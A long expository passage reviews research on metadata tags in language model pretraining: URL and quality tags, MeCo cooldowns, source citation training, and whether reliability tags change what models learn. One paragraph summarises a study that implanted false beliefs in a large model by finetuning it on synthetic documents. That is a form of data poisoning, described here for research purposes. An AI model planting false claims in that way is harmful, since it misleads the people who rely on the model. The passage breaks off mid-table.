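A tag spares the model some guesswork about what it is reading. Suppose a corpus contains only newspaper articles and forum posts. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes an untagged model's prediction as an average over the possible sources:

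p(next | text) = p(next | text, newspaper) · p(newspaper | text) + p(next | text, forum) · p(forum | text)

Say the text so far is "The council voted to" and the next word is "reopen". A newspaper continues this way with probability 0.2 and a forum post with probability 0.02, and the wording so far makes a newspaper 70% likely. The untagged prediction is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.146, which gives a loss of 1.92. With a tag that identifies the newspaper, the prediction is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. (The paper goes on to replace source names with a large set of learned features, which a separate encoder passes to the model.)

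Lower loss is expected while the source tag is present, but it's less obvious that the model should still be better after the tag is removed.

### Benchmark results

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. They tested the models on ten standard benchmarks of general knowledge, school science and common sense. Each prompt included five solved examples and no tag. The standard model averaged 55.7 and the MeCo model 56.7. A standard model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7, so MeCo reached that level with a third less data. Adding the tags took almost no extra work, because the dataset already included the addresses.

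The gain was uneven across the ten benchmarks. The MeCo model scored 5.2 points higher on a set of elementary science questions and 3.3 points higher on a test of common misconceptions, but up to 1.6 points lower on three others. It was no better at predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) was 13.3, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. MeCo therefore predicted web text less well than the 240-billion-token model, even though both averaged 56.7 on the benchmarks.

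The cooldown was essential. A model trained only on tagged text scored 50.3 when tested without tags, more than five points below the standard model. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the score fell from 42.7 to 28.8, not far above guessing. Mixing in 10% untagged documents throughout training, instead of saving them for the end, gave 56.4. Lengthening the cooldown to 20% made little difference (56.8), and at 30% the score fell to 56.2.

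Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model sizes and two other corpora:

| Parameters | Corpus | Training tokens | Standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 |
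| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 |

Each score comes from a single training run, because pretraining is expensive. To estimate the noise, the team completed the last 10% of the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, using different data each time. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but because the runs shared the first 90% of their training, this spread doesn't measure how much two models trained from scratch would differ. MeCo's higher score in all six comparisons is better evidence that the tags help, since that would happen about once in 64 tries if they did nothing. Taken alone, the 0.2-point gain for the smallest model could easily be noise.

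### Which metadata help

In May 2025, Fan and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They compared tags giving a page's full URL, its quality score, or its topic and format, chosen from 576 combinations. They put the tag at the start of every 4,096-token window, so it stayed in context to the end of a long article. They left the tag empty for 10% of the corpus, spread evenly through training, and had no separate cooldown.

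Only the address helped. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 over nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for standard training. It had matched the standard model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7. Earlier experiments on artificial grammars had suggested that tags help only when the prompt is long enough.

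The team also trained a model by MeCo's procedure but could not reproduce its gain: the model scored 46.7 with five examples and 46.2 with none. Fan and colleagues suggest that the different data, models or testing software could be responsible. Both teams found that web addresses help, but they disagree about how to get a model to work without them. Gao and colleagues got slightly better results from a cooldown than from mixing, while the EPFL team found that mixing worked and the cooldown didn't. Both rankings are tentative without repeated runs.

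That November, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues asked in a follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), whether the other tags had failed because they were too coarse. FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages that score below 3 for educational value, so a rounded score can only be 3, 4 or 5. The team tried multiplying the classifier's unrounded score by ten, which gave tags such as "37". They also replaced the fixed list of topics and formats with free-form labels that a language model wrote for each page. The table gives the averages with five solved examples in the prompt.

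| Tag | In front of the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, unrounded | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 | not tested |

Only the finer tags helped when placed before the text. The model with unrounded scores and the model with addresses each needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final result, although the one with scores finished a little lower than the one with addresses. The model with freely worded labels needed 80 billion.

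These results are more reliable than the earlier ones because the team averaged three runs for every tag that beat standard training. However, the standard model's nine scores are identical to those from May, so they seem to come from a single run. A model trained with an empty pair of markers in front of each document also scored 46.7, which makes it less likely that the standard model's score was unusually low.

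MeCo's results fit the same pattern. Even scrambled web addresses worked, and so did two- or three-word topics generated by a language model, such as "technology leader biography". With these topics, Gao and colleagues' model scored 56.6, almost the same as with domain names, but generating the topics took about as much computing as training the model.

Combining tags gave no lasting gain over standard training. In the November experiments, a model that got both the address and the unrounded score learned faster at first but ended at about the level of standard training. In May, a model that got the address and the rounded score had reached 46.1, below the standard model. This is odd, since a model could in principle ignore the second tag. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two tags group the documents in conflicting ways, but they haven't tested that explanation.

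### How much of the gain comes from the source

A full web address carries more than the name of the source. Take an invented address for the Courier's article:

```
https://www.millbrookcourier.example/news/council-votes-to-reopen-eastgate-bridge
```

*Beyond URLs* tested the parts of the URL separately. With only "https://" in front of each document, the model scored 46.6, no better than standard training. It scored 47.2 with the domain name, 46.9 with everything after the domain name, and 47.7 with the full URL. The domain name, which identifies the source, therefore accounted for about half of the gain, and the rest depended on the text after it, which often summarises the page.

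The summary in the address also makes the training loss misleading. If the address contains "eastgate-bridge", the model can copy those words when predicting the headline, which lowers the loss without teaching the model anything more about the world. Of the tags that improved benchmark scores, only the full address made the training loss fall visibly faster.

The model trained with the five meaningless tokens scored 47.1, even though the tokens were the same for every document and so carried no information about the source. The team found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, possibly because it had learned to store its own quality estimate there. If so, part of a tag's effect may come from giving the model a place to store such a summary.

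Models trained with addresses did represent authorship better internally. The team ran 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 journalists through the trained models, then trained a small classifier to identify the author from a model's internal activations. The classifier did best on models trained with addresses or freely worded labels and worst on the standard model. Those tags don't normally name a journalist, so the models must have learned the differences in style from the text.

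More recent work has moved further from labelling a document's source towards describing its content. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, put a one-sentence summary in another language before each English document. Average scores in five languages rose by 0.49 points (Bengali) to 8.52 points (Japanese). The Japanese gain is somewhat inflated because the standard model's score on one of the three tests dropped at the last checkpoint. For Hindi and Bengali, the gains depended on pairing each summary with its own document, so extra text in those languages can't explain them.

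### Tags after the text

Developers can also put the tag after the text and include it in the loss, which adds a term for ln p(tag | x₁, …, x_T). The model then has to predict the topic, quality or address of the Courier's article from its text.

Placing labels or scores after the text can also help, as the right-hand column of the table shows. With freely worded labels or rounded quality scores there, the model needed about 20% fewer tokens to match standard training. Rounded scores worked better than unrounded ones, the reverse of the result when scores came before the text. The model with unrounded scores learned to predict them very accurately, and the team suspects that too much of its training went into this. Consistent with that explanation, probes recovered quality slightly better from its internal activations than from those of the model with rounded scores, but recovered topic less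 well.

Putting the address after the text gave a score of 46.8, which is no real improvement. But those benchmarks matter little to someone who wants a model to name its sources. A model that has learned to predict "Millbrook Courier" from a Courier story might be able to name the Courier when it later repeats a fact from that story.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn to cite the documents it was trained on. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the documents and finetuned it to answer questions and cite the identifier. The finetuning questions covered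 half of the documents and the test used the other half, so the model had to recall identifiers it had seen only in pretraining.

A single identifier at the end of the document, where the Courier puts its footer, failed to teach attribution. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model learns to produce the identifier after reading the whole document, whereas a question brings up only one of its facts. An identifier at the start also did badly, and it made the model's answers worse, perhaps because the model had learned to depend on an identifier that the questions didn't include.

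Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. But the repeats increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that takes less compute to train is to leave one identifier at the end and teach the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, but this makes every answer longer.

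The model also needed training on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. The team had to block attention between documents that shared a training window, because otherwise the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents.

The work above used very simple sentences about invented people. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Putting the title at the end of each document let the model cite passages it had memorised word for word, but it rarely cited the right document for a reworded fact. Putting the title after every sentence helped only slightly.

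They had another language model write practice questions. Some name the document and ask for a fact, such as "According to 'Council votes to reopen Eastgate bridge', what did the council decide?" Others leave out the title and train the model to end its answer with the right one. Compared with putting the title at the end of each document, this raised citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim, by up to 30.2 percentage points in models with three and seven billion parameters. Those models also cited more reliably than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 gave better answers.

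Scores were still rising when the practice material reached 16 times the size of the original corpus, and no developer is likely to use that much for the whole web. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting such training to sources that people would want a model to cite, such as Wikipedia. That would probably leave out the Courier. The alternative is to look for the source after the model has answered. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained a separate program to search a known set of documents. It put a supporting document in its top ten for 52.2% of answers, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search.

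### Source tags in a large model

StepFun also used tags to train a model far larger than those in the experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token, pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens. StepFun put a readable string before each training example, giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. For the Courier's article, the string might contain "Web", "EN", "news" and the newspaper's name.

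StepFun treated the loss in two stages. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the tag as well as the text. After that, the tag stayed in front but no longer counted towards the loss:

first stage: loss on tag and text = −[ln p(tag) + Σ ln p(x_t | tag, x₁, …, x_t₋₁)]

second stage: loss on text only = −Σ ln p(x_t | tag, x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

The company reasoned that the model had by then learned to use the tags, so the remaining training could go entirely into the text. Because the tag comes first, the model can learn little from predicting it beyond how common each kind of document is and which labels go together.

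The appendix on these tags cites the earlier research as motivation, but it doesn't compare the model with an untagged one or mention a cooldown. The case therefore shows that a developer thought tags worth using at this scale, but not how much they contributed. The pipeline also handles opt-outs and source tags differently. StepFun reports that its crawler obeys robots.txt, so an opt-out there would keep an article out altogether, while the source of an article that gets in is included in the text the model reads.

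### Tags in training and tags in the prompt

If a model answers better when its prompt names a source or a country, that could be because it trained on such tags or because the prompt contains useful information. To separate these explanations, *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, either with each article's address, country and continent in front or with no tags. It then tested the models with and without tags in the prompt.

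The test used questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" Each of the 1,700 pairs consists of the same question for two countries. A pair counts as switched if the model's scores move towards the locally correct answer for both countries.

| Tags in training | Tags in the prompt | Pairs switched, 1 billion parameters | Pairs switched, 3 billion parameters |
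|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% |

The zeros are by design, since the two prompts are identical without a tag. Comparing the last two rows shows that training with tags added 1.74 points for the smaller model and 2.77 for the larger one, or about 30 and 47 pairs. Most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt, which worked even for models that had never trained on a tag.

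Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores over five orderings of the answer options, but they trained only one model per setting. They acknowledge that they would need repeated training runs to measure how much results vary between runs. The larger model gained more, which is encouraging, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence of a trend.

They also compared how well one-billion-parameter models predicted news articles that the models hadn't trained on. The address alone brought nearly all the benefit of the full tag, which also gave the country and continent, probably because an address often reveals the country through its ending or the outlet's name. But when the team left a continent out of training, the models did worse on its news even with tags. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that developers should keep geographic metadata when they prepare a corpus.

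### Licence tags

None of these studies put a licence in a tag, probably because FineWeb-Edu has no licence column to copy from. Researchers could test licence tags on the Common Pile or C5, which do have one, by adding a line such as "Licence: CC BY 4.0" to each document.

There is little reason to expect a licence tag to speed up training. A handful of standard licences would divide a corpus about as coarsely as the rounded quality scores did, and putting those scores in front of the text had no effect. A better reason to try a licence tag would be to teach a model to state the licence of text or code it reproduces. The results on document identifiers suggest that one notice per document would not be enough for this, wherever it was placed, and that the developer would need to repeat the notice or write practice questions about it. The labels would also have to be correct. If a whole page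 were labelled with a licence that covered only a photograph on it, the model would learn that mistake.

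## Why do source tags help, and when do they hurt?

To predict the next word of an untagged document, a model has to judge what kind of document it is reading as well as how that kind of document continues. For any number of sources, the formula from the newspaper-and-forum example becomes

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, source) · p(source | text)

where the sum runs over all the sources. A tag makes the second factor unnecessary, because it identifies the source before the text begins. That alone doesn't explain why, after a cooldown, the model still does slightly better on questions that carry no tag.

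### How much guesswork a tag saves

Suppose again that "reopen" follows "The council voted to" with probability 0.2 in a newspaper and 0.02 in a forum post, and that this text comes from a newspaper. The untagged model's loss depends on how strongly the earlier words indicate the source.

| Probability of a newspaper, given the text so far | Probability of "reopen", no tag | Loss, no tag | Loss, with tag |
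|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.110 | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| 70% | 0.146 | 1.92 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.198 | 1.62 | 1.61 |

The tag saves 0.60 when the text gives no clue to its source, and almost nothing when the text already makes the source clear. In the 70% case, the word "reopen" raises the probability that the source is a newspaper to 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.146, or 96%. Because text can reveal its source this quickly, most of the saving should come in the opening words of a document.

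*Steerable by Design* identifies the average reduction in loss from a tag as the mutual information between the tag and the coming text, given the text so far. A tag can therefore lower the loss only by providing information that the model couldn't have inferred from what it had already read.

StepFun cites this reduced uncertainty as a reason for using tags. But a model can come to depend on them. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the perplexity of two one-billion-parameter models on 1,000 news articles, where lower is better. The model trained with tags scored 9.33 when the articles had tags and 10.45 when they didn't. The model trained without tags scored 9.85 with them and 9.97 without. Removing the tags therefore turned the first model's 0.52-point advantage into a 0.48-point disadvantage.

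That tagged model had no cooldown. MeCo's cooldown removes the dependence on tags, and its models still score about a point higher on benchmarks, so they must have learned something from the tags that remains when the tags are gone.

### Scrambled names and missing labels

Gao and colleagues changed what the tag contained to find out why it helps. The middle column of the table gives their averages over ten benchmarks. The last column leaves out the elementary science questions, the benchmark on which MeCo gained most.

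| Tag | Ten benchmarks | Other nine |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 55.7 | 56.8 |
| Domain name | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Random string in place of each domain name | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| Domain name for the top 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| Domain name for the top 2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.3 | 57.2 |

The most informative result is that random strings worked as well as real site names. A string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" always stood for the same site, but its spelling didn't indicate whether that site was an encyclopaedia or a newspaper. Gao and colleagues conclude that tags help by marking which documents belong together, and that their wording doesn't matter. A domain ending such as "org" also groups documents, but it puts Wikipedia in with every charity and hobby club that uses it.

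They also conclude that rare sites contribute to the gain, since labelling only the most common sites did worse than labelling them all. The evidence for this is thin. The top 0.2% of sites, with more than about 1,000 documents each, supply 42% of the text. The rest were labelled "unknown", and the Courier would certainly be among them. Extending the labels to 65% of the text didn't raise the score. The whole shortfall came from one set of science questions, and on the other nine benchmarks, labelling only the most common sites did slightly better than labelling them all.

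The match between real and random names doesn't settle why source tags help. Scrambling hides what a name's spelling gives away, but a model can still learn what kind of text follows each string. After thousands of documents that begin with "7dsjuj3a-olp0", it could associate that string with careful, factual prose as easily as it could "en.wikipedia.org". The result is therefore compatible with both of the hypotheses that Gao and colleagues put forward. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may only organise what it learns by group, without learning which groups are better.

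The scrambling test also doesn't rule out that a tag helps partly by marking where a new document starts. In most of their runs, Gao and colleagues stopped the model from attending to other documents in the same training window. When they allowed it, the standard model's average score fell from 55.7 to 55.0, while MeCo's fell only from 56.7 to 56.6. They suspect that the tags helped the model handle unrelated neighbouring documents. If so, tags will appear more valuable in pipelines that don't separate documents.

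### The copying effect

A model given a full web address can copy words from it when predicting the headline, which Fan and colleagues call the copying effect. When they put only the part of the address after the domain name in front of each document, the training loss fell nearly as fast as with the full address, but the model scored barely higher on the benchmarks than one given standard training. A fast-falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a tag is helping. Copying may even hinder learning, because the model gets little practice predicting a word from anything else when it can copy that word from the address.

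A model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, is an equally poor guide to what helps. Much of the attention went to "https://", which is the same in front of every document and produced no gain on its own. Models often attend heavily to a constant opening token.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the five meaningless tokens helped by giving the model somewhere to store a summary of the document. Attention to those tokens did vary with a document's quality, though not with its topic or format. But "https://" is also a constant string at the start of every document, so it should have worked equally well as storage. New tokens may be easier for a model to repurpose because they have no earlier use, or the half-point gap between the two models' scores may be mostly noise.

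Fan and colleagues also noticed larger sudden jumps in the loss during standard training than in the runs with helpful tags, so tags may make training more stable. They haven't tested whether the added stability causes any of the gain.

### Help that later goes away

In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) give a different explanation, which is that extra text in front of an example can make each training step more accurate. They tested this by having a three-billion-parameter model translate a string of characters through five invented languages in turn, without writing down the steps between. Phrasebooks list what each pair of characters becomes at each step. Every character of the answer depends on ten characters of the input, so it is very hard to work out the individual rules from finished translations.

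The team first taught the model to use phrasebooks in general, with many random sets of rules. They then trained it on one fixed set, placing the relevant phrasebook extracts before each example and leaving them out of the loss, as MeCo does with its tags. At test time, the model got no extracts.

A model trained with phrasebook extracts learned the translation from about a tenth as many examples as one trained without them, but only if Zhu and colleagues randomly dropped some of the rules during training. Dropping 20% was enough for perfect accuracy. When the extracts were always complete, the model learned to look rules up and never memorised them. Extracts with wrong rules also failed, as did correct ones when the model hadn't first learned to use phrasebooks. They also prove, for a simplified learner, that the reduction in examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

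A domain name contains no rules, so there is no reason to expect a tenfold saving from it, but the same reasoning can still apply in a weaker form. Suppose a model followed the mixture formula exactly and had just read "reopen" in the 70% case. Training would adjust its predictions for each source in proportion to that source's probability, so 4% of the adjustment would go to predictions for forum posts, where it doesn't belong. For a word that both sources use equally often, the misdirected share would be 30%. A tag would reduce the misdirected share to zero in either case.

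Two of Gao and colleagues' results fit this account. A model trained only on tagged text became dependent on the tags, like the model that always had complete extracts. MeCo's lead over standard training also grew from 0.1 points after 48 billion tokens to 1.4 after 128 billion, as expected if a model has to learn to use tags before it can learn from them. But the lead may also have grown because every checkpoint's training ended with the same 16 billion untagged tokens, so tagged text made up a smaller share of the training for early checkpoints.

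### Artificial grammars and short prompts

The clearest evidence that source tags can hurt comes from artificial languages. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated their training text from grammars, so they knew exactly which hidden choices produced each sequence.

Each sequence starts as a single symbol. Rules then replace every symbol with two or three new ones, and this step is repeated until it has happened five times, so the final sequence has 32 to 243 symbols. Each of the five levels has two possible sets of rules, and one is chosen at random for the whole sequence. This gives 2⁵ = 32 grammars, which serve as the sources.

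A tag in front of the sequence reveals the choices at none, one, three or all five levels, with blanks for the rest. The tag doesn't count towards the loss. Half of the training sequences had only blanks, so even the fully tagged model was often trained without tags. All the tests below used blanks.

The team gave each model the opening of a sequence and checked whether its continuation obeyed the rules. The table gives the share of valid continuations.

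| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

When given five tokens, the untagged model usually succeeded, but the fully tagged model never did. With 25 tokens, the fully tagged model did about as well as the untagged one, and the partially tagged model did best, beating the untagged model by about six points. Full tags brought no clear gain at any length.

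Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two factors in the mixture formula. Training on tagged sequences teaches the model p(next | text, source), which is easier to learn when the source is known. It doesn't teach the model p(source | text), because the tag already gives the source. At test time the model has to estimate that second factor itself. Tags therefore help when a long prompt makes the source obvious, because the first factor is better trained, but they hurt when the prompt is short, because the model has had no practice inferring the source.

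They checked this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the hidden choices from a model's internal activations. After five tokens, the probe did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five levels revealed, but clearly better on the untagged model. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

The explanation is plausible, but I would not treat the 0.00 as a reliable estimate of the harm to ordinary models.

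The models' losses are inconsistent with it. On text without tags, all four models predicted the next token equally well, both on average and at each position the team checked. After five tokens, for example, the loss was 0.8867 for the untagged model and 0.8866 for the fully tagged one. A model that almost never produces a valid sequence should give valid sequences almost no probability, so its loss on them should be very high. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that being worse at guessing the source is offset by being better at using it, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position. The way the continuations were generated may explain part of the discrepancy. If a program always picks the most likely token, for instance, a slight lean towards the wrong grammar can ruin every sequence.

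It is also puzzling that the fully tagged model didn't learn p(source | text). It saw half as many untagged sequences as the standard model, but less practice would normally only slow that learning.

### Short prompts in ordinary English

On real text the harm is much milder. In the May 2025 experiments by Fan and colleagues, where address tags helped only if the prompt held solved examples, other tags did some damage when it held none:

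| Tag in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.3 | 46.7 |

The pattern matches the grammar experiments, but the losses are less than a point rather than a collapse. One reason may be that a question in ordinary English reveals more about its likely source than five symbols of an artificial language do. But solved examples also show the model what form the answer should take, besides lengthening the prompt, so the table can't establish that inferring the source made the difference.

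Prompt length can't explain the worst result on real text, the fall to 50.3 when Gao and colleagues trained a model only on tagged documents, because every prompt in that test included five examples. About three-quarters of the fall came from two of the ten benchmarks: a test of common sense, where the score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2, and the harder set of school science questions. On the test of common misconceptions, the model scored 41.0, compared with 35.2 under standard training. Untagged text was unfamiliar to this model, and for some reason that hurt its scores far more on some kinds of question than on others.

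### What probes find inside the models

Probes of models trained on real text seem at first to contradict Higuchi and colleagues. In Fan and colleagues' November experiments, the standard model came last when a classifier was used to recover a document's author, topic or quality, although none of the models had a tag to read.

The amount of text the models had processed reconciles the two findings. Fan and colleagues took the activations at the hundredth token, or at the end of shorter documents. By that point, the tagged models in the grammar experiments had almost caught up. Neither result shows what a model trained on web pages has inferred after five or ten words. Probing at several early positions would test this and take little compute.

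Mukherjee and colleagues' probe shows the largest differences but is the weakest evidence. Their classifier identified an article's continent 91.5% of the time and its country 89.5% using a model trained with addresses, compared with 67.5% and 52.0% using a model trained without them. But they took the first model's activations at the last token of the tag and the second's at the last token of the headline. Nearly 43% of the addresses in the training data contain a country code, so the classifier could often have gotten the country from the address. Its higher accuracy therefore need not mean that the first model understood the news better.

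### How to tell the explanations apart

Grouping has the best support so far, because random strings worked as well as real names. It may help by making the learning signal more accurate. The storage explanation is weaker, because "https://" did not help. Copying accounts for some of the fall in training loss but very little of the gain on benchmarks.

Gao and colleagues' ablations don't test real domain names assigned to documents at random, which would help to decide between these explanations. The Courier's story might get a recipe site's name, and the next Courier story a university's. Such tags would look like MeCo's and mark the start of each document just as well, but they would carry no information about which documents belong together. A team could train models with correct names, randomly assigned names, one fixed string on every document, and no tag, all with the same cooldown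 and at least three runs each. If grouping produces the gain, only the correct names should help. If extra storage or marking boundaries produces it, the random names and the fixed string should help about as much as the correct names.

Changing when the tags appear in training would test Zhu and colleagues' account. If a model must be able to use tags before it can learn from them, tags in the first third of training should have little effect, and the same number in the middle third should have more.

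Researchers could find out when tags hurt by training models with different shares of untagged text and testing each one on prompts of 5, 20, 100 and 500 tokens. If tagged models do worse on short prompts because they had too little practice at inferring the source, the weakness should shrink steadily as the share of untagged text rises. In the grammar experiments, leaving half the text untagged was not enough, but Fan and colleagues' address-tagged model showed no loss on short prompts with only a tenth untagged.

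None of this would distinguish between Gao and colleagues' two hypotheses, that the model favours useful sources or that it merely sorts its sources, because the names would have to be correct in either case. Telling them apart requires testing whether a model learns more from a document tagged with a good source than from the same document tagged with a bad one.

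## Do tags teach a model which sources to believe?

Suppose the training text includes a Courier report that Eastgate bridge reopened in May and a forum post that says June, each tagged with its web address. The tags could have three effects. They could help the model predict each source's text, so that it writes "May" after the Courier's address and "June" after the forum's. They could make it learn more from the Courier, so that it answers "May" when someone asks about the bridge without using a tag. Or they could make it reject the forum's claims, so that it wouldn't answer "June" even if no other document gave a date.

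Ordinary training directly rewards only prediction. The model has to predict the word "June" to lower the loss on the forum post, whether or not the bridge opened then. Treating the post as unreliable lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict some other document, such as a later article about the May opening.

### Random strings as a mark of reliability

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether tagging a document can change how much a model learns from it. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on documents about 4,000 famous people, and hid most of the names behind made-up aliases. Some documents were definitions, which linked an alias to a person, and others were questions about an alias, with answers. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six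 characters. The strings below are illustrative.

| Round | Tag | Definition | Answers in the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty | xyz Cleopatra | fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | plovmk | abc Socrates | don't fit Socrates |
| 2 | qwerty | bgn Darwin | no questions |
| 2 | plovmk | qwe Curie | no questions |

In the first round, definitions with one tag always helped the model predict the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. The second round contained only definitions of new aliases, so it did not reward the model for treating the two tags differently. The team then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

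The model did better on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot this effect but don't give a number for it, describing the differences as "small but significant" over 20 repetitions with fresh strings. They call it implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model learns without explicit instruction that a marker goes with useful text, and then absorbs more from text with that marker. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model could predict both equally well but made more use of the ones tagged as reliable.

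The gap widened when the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But on those questions, definitions with a third string that the model had never seen did better than definitions with the reliable tag. The team can't explain this result, which leaves open whether a good record makes a model trust a source more than an unknown one or only more than one with a bad record. When they trained on both rounds' text together, definitions with the reliable tag did better than those with the third string.

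A tag that was right half the time had no effect, and the gap grew as the tag became more predictive. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with that tag more than correct definitions with the other tag. A model could therefore readily learn the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right.

Within one model family, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. That may be partly because the test requires a model to know facts about the people. The effect weakened as the batch size (the number of documents the training program averages over before each adjustment) grew, and it nearly disappeared when a batch contained the whole dataset. Accuracy in general also fell at large batch sizes, so this result is hard to interpret.

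The tag's position also mattered. When the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and absent on direct questions about the name. A notice in a web page's footer would have the same disadvantage.

### How the model might learn to trust a tag

The proposed mechanism involves gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it nudges the model's parameters. For a definition d and a question q about the same alias, the team computed

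alignment = average of cos(gradient of d, gradient of q)

The cosine is 1 when both documents push the parameters in the same direction, so that learning the definition also teaches the answer. After the first round, but before any training on the new definitions, the cosine was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The same kind of sentence therefore moved the model further towards the matching answers when it carried that tag.

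Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training in small batches favours parameters for which different documents' gradients agree. Agreement between the gradients of an unreliable definition and those of its questions would make the model's answers worse, because the model would be following the definition. The batch-size result fits this hypothesis, but they don't regard the mechanism as settled.

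They also considered whether the model stores definitions in different places according to their tags and learns to retrieve from only one of those places. In the main setup, a probe of the model's activations as it processed a question couldn't recover which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably doesn't look up a claim's source when it answers. A developer could train a model to rely more on the Courier without the model being able to name the Courier as its source.

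### Later tests of the idea

The team got the same effect with questions about books and films, with other language models, and with an image classifier. The effect also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites 2023 experiments by Berglund and colleagues as a similar finding. It explains both findings by proposing that the model infers how reliable a source is because that hypothesis would account for the pattern in what it has read.

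Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic documents. It implanted false claims in a 70-billion-parameter model by finetuning it on synthetic news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated the claims as true. Rewriting the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody made no difference to how firmly the model held the claims. Replacing technical language with plain language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

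This result is compatible with the experiment with random strings. All of the documents about a claim agreed, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a conflicting one, and no questions rewarded it for trusting the credible source. But the result suggests that pretraining had not given the model a strong tendency to learn more from prestigious sources, even though models often prefer such sources when a prompt names them.

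### Marking good text among worthless text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect, in a setting where "useful" meant something different. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each containing about 48 bits of information such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They measured

capacity ratio = bits of knowledge learned / number of parameters

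When a model trained only on useful biographies, with each fact appearing 100 times, the best ratios were at least 1. The team then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, taken from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. In some runs, a special token preceded every useful biography.

| Times the model saw each useful fact | Capacity ratio, no marker | Capacity ratio, with marker |
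|---|---|---|
| 100 | down by a factor of 20 | down by a factor of 2 |
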